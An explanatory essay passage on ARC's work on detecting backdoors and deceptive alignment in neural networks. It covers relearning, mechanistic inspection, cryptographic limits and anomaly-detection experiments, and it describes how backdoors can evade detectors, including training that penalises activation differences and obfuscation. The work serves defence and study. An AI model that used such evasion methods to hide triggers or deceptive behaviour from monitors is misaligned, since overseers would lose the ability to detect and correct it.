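With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on ε and the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. ARC says that for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless that falls below one half, which guessing always achieves. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the best guarantee is therefore between 98.5 and 99.95 percent.

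The defender wins by relearning the function. They draw random inputs, record the suspect function's answers, learn a new function from these, and check its prediction for the input in question. They repeat this many times and take a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's answer, they reject the input.

Each new function must learn from few enough samples that they probably miss the backdoor. With ε at one in a million, each learns from about 200,000 inputs, and the chance that these include any input on which f and f* disagree is at most one in five. Most of the new functions therefore learn only from outputs that match f's, so their vote approximates f's output.

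The general learning method behind this result takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. For these classes, the defender can use that algorithm instead and defend in polynomial time, as long as ε is small enough.

Applied to deceptive alignment, the result leaves a gap between misbehavior common enough for training to correct and misbehavior rare enough for the defender to detect. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, a VC dimension to match, and a billion training examples. If it misbehaved on one input in a million, it would do so about a thousand times during training, which would probably correct it. If it misbehaved on one in a trillion, training would probably miss it, but the defender could win at least 98.5 percent of the time. The trigger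 in the example above, at one input in a billion, lies between these cases. It would appear about once in training, and the strongest attacker could keep the defender from doing much better than guessing.

ARC doesn't expect relearning to work against real deception even when the numbers are favourable. Relearning works in the game because it avoids a randomly chosen trigger. A new model trained from scratch could develop the same deception as the suspect model, and the vote would then match the suspect model's output in the cases where it deceives. Other ways of making a model more "normal" have a similar weakness, because deceptive reasoning might be the kind of simple, general strategy they tend to produce.

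### Defence by inspecting the mechanism

For decision trees, the defender can win without relearning anything. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves at least 20 questions deep together receive less than 0.1 percent of random inputs, so the defender can reject any input that goes that deep.

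To see why this catches the trigger, suppose ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the trigger's leaf is j questions deep in the original tree and k questions deep in the backdoored one, such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of the total, so j + k must be at least 40. But the trigger was drawn at random after the attacker chose the original tree, so j is almost certainly below 20. Then k must be more than 20, and the test rejects the trigger.

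The test takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function computed its answer instead of comparing the answer with samples. They think this approach is more promising against deceptive alignment than relearning, because a defence that recognised how a model concluded it was in training wouldn't depend on the trigger being random. But they had few examples of mechanistic defences.

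A defence that looks for a gate receiving an unusual combination of values can miss a trigger. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with an example, a logical formula that disagrees with a much simpler one on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate looks unusual on the trigger. But when the formula is rewritten in an equivalent form, one part of it equals 1 on the trigger and very rarely otherwise. With 40 input bits, that part equals 1 on only about one in 550 billion random inputs. A defender therefore has to find the right way to describe the computation before looking for anything unusual in it.

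### Why general circuits have no efficient defence

For circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof rests on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from.

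After obfuscation, an inspector can no longer tell from the circuit's structure whether it treats a particular input as special. The circuit still contains that information, and a defender with unlimited computation could win by relearning the function, because the attacker in this proof changes the answer on only one input in 2ⁿ. But no defender can extract the information in a reasonable time. Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so the result rules out an efficient method that would work against every possible backdoored network.

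It doesn't rule out a heuristic argument that exposes the backdoor, because the attacker could write one down. Like the no-coincidence conjecture, it leaves open how anyone else would find that argument.

### What the training record adds

ARC answers that the advice could come from the training process. A developer who worries about deceptive alignment can observe all of training as well as the finished weights. In the cryptographic proof, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. ARC also thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation. It still expects trained networks to be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to understand them.

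Accidental deception should be easier to explain than an attacker's backdoor. An attacker can choose the weights to hide the trigger, whereas ordinary training selects weights for low loss, and hiding a mechanism from inspectors doesn't lower the loss. This argument fails if developers train a model against a detector, because avoiding detection then lowers the loss.

The training record may be less useful than the comparison with a secret key suggests. A key is a short string that immediately explains the trigger, while a training record contains all the data and every update to the weights, most of it irrelevant to the trigger. Someone still has to find the relevant part, and the theorem about circuits doesn't guarantee that this is feasible. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation, but the 2024 paper proves nothing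 about that version.

ARC currently plans to monitor training and build the advice as training proceeds. This would use the training record in the way this answer requires, but it depends on the "train and explain" proposal, which is still unproven.

The answer also works only for developers who have the training record and can trust it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually gets only the weights. An insider who alters the weights after training can leave the change out of the record. If an attacker has corrupted the training data, the record contains the corrupted examples, but they may look harmless among billions of others. ARC's argument is therefore much stronger for deception that arises on its own in a developer's own model than for sabotage.

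### Flagging outputs that lack the usual explanation

ARC has also proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses explanations without requiring the developer to know in advance what a trigger looks like. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging when an AI produces an output for "unusual reasons". The developer first explains why the model behaves as it does on a trusted set of inputs. A monitor then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output on each new input, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

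ARC's late-2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to camera tampering. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) If a model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond in its vault only because it predicts that someone will tamper with them, the usual explanation, that the diamond will stay there, no longer applies. The monitor Xu discussed with Filan, for the system that waits until day 50, works on the same principle.

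Such a monitor could catch the trigger that made the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ wrong. The usual explanation for the absence of catastrophes is that three unrelated, rare conditions would have to coincide. The trigger makes them coincide, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ under that explanation, so the monitor can raise an alarm the first time this happens, even though nobody knew about the correlation. But it would have to stop the output before the output does harm, and it would need an explanation that identifies the three conditions. Read's formula shows that the relevant conditions may not correspond to any visible part of the computation.

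Experiments so far have used statistical methods in place of an explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave untruthfully in some circumstances. The detectors compared a model's internal features on new inputs with those from a trusted training environment. Most backdoor detectors are built on the assumption that a rare codeword or pattern causes the odd behaviour, but these were not. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs very well on some tasks, but none did well in every case.

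*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports stronger results on language models with planted backdoors. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For a simple trigger, the new method and older ones based on internal activity all exceeded 0.94 once the model had trained on 4,096 samples. In another comparison, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 at every stage of backdoor training tested.

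The most relevant test used a model trained to evade detectors that rely on internal activity. The training penalised differences between the model's activity on clean and triggered inputs, which earlier work had shown can defeat those detectors. The new method doesn't depend on patterns of activity, and it detected the backdoor perfectly. This is encouraging, but the model was trained to evade other detectors, and an attacker who knew about the new method could try to train against it as well.

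A high AUROC can also be much less useful than it sounds when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches every triggered input and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones, so its AUROC is at least 0.99. If one input in a billion carries the trigger, the detector raises about ten million false alarms for each real one. To reduce that to a hundred, it would have to flag only one clean input in ten million. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30 million clean inputs with no false alarms, by the 3/N rule.

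Researchers also disagree about whether backdoors cause unusual activity inside a model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which triggered inputs caused abnormal internal activity, and examines whether different backdoors share a mechanism that one detector could recognise. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studied models deliberately trained with harmless triggers, warns that a detector that looks for unusual activity may miss a backdoor planted during a model's initial training if the backdoor works through the model's normal mechanisms.

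A monitor of the kind ARC wants might avoid this blind spot if its explanation traces the model's behavior back far enough. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer in French by activating the same circuit that French text normally activates. The monitor would miss the trigger if its explanation covered only how this circuit produces French, since that also accounts for the triggered output. It would flag the trigger if the explanation also included why the circuit is normally active, because the user has not written in French.
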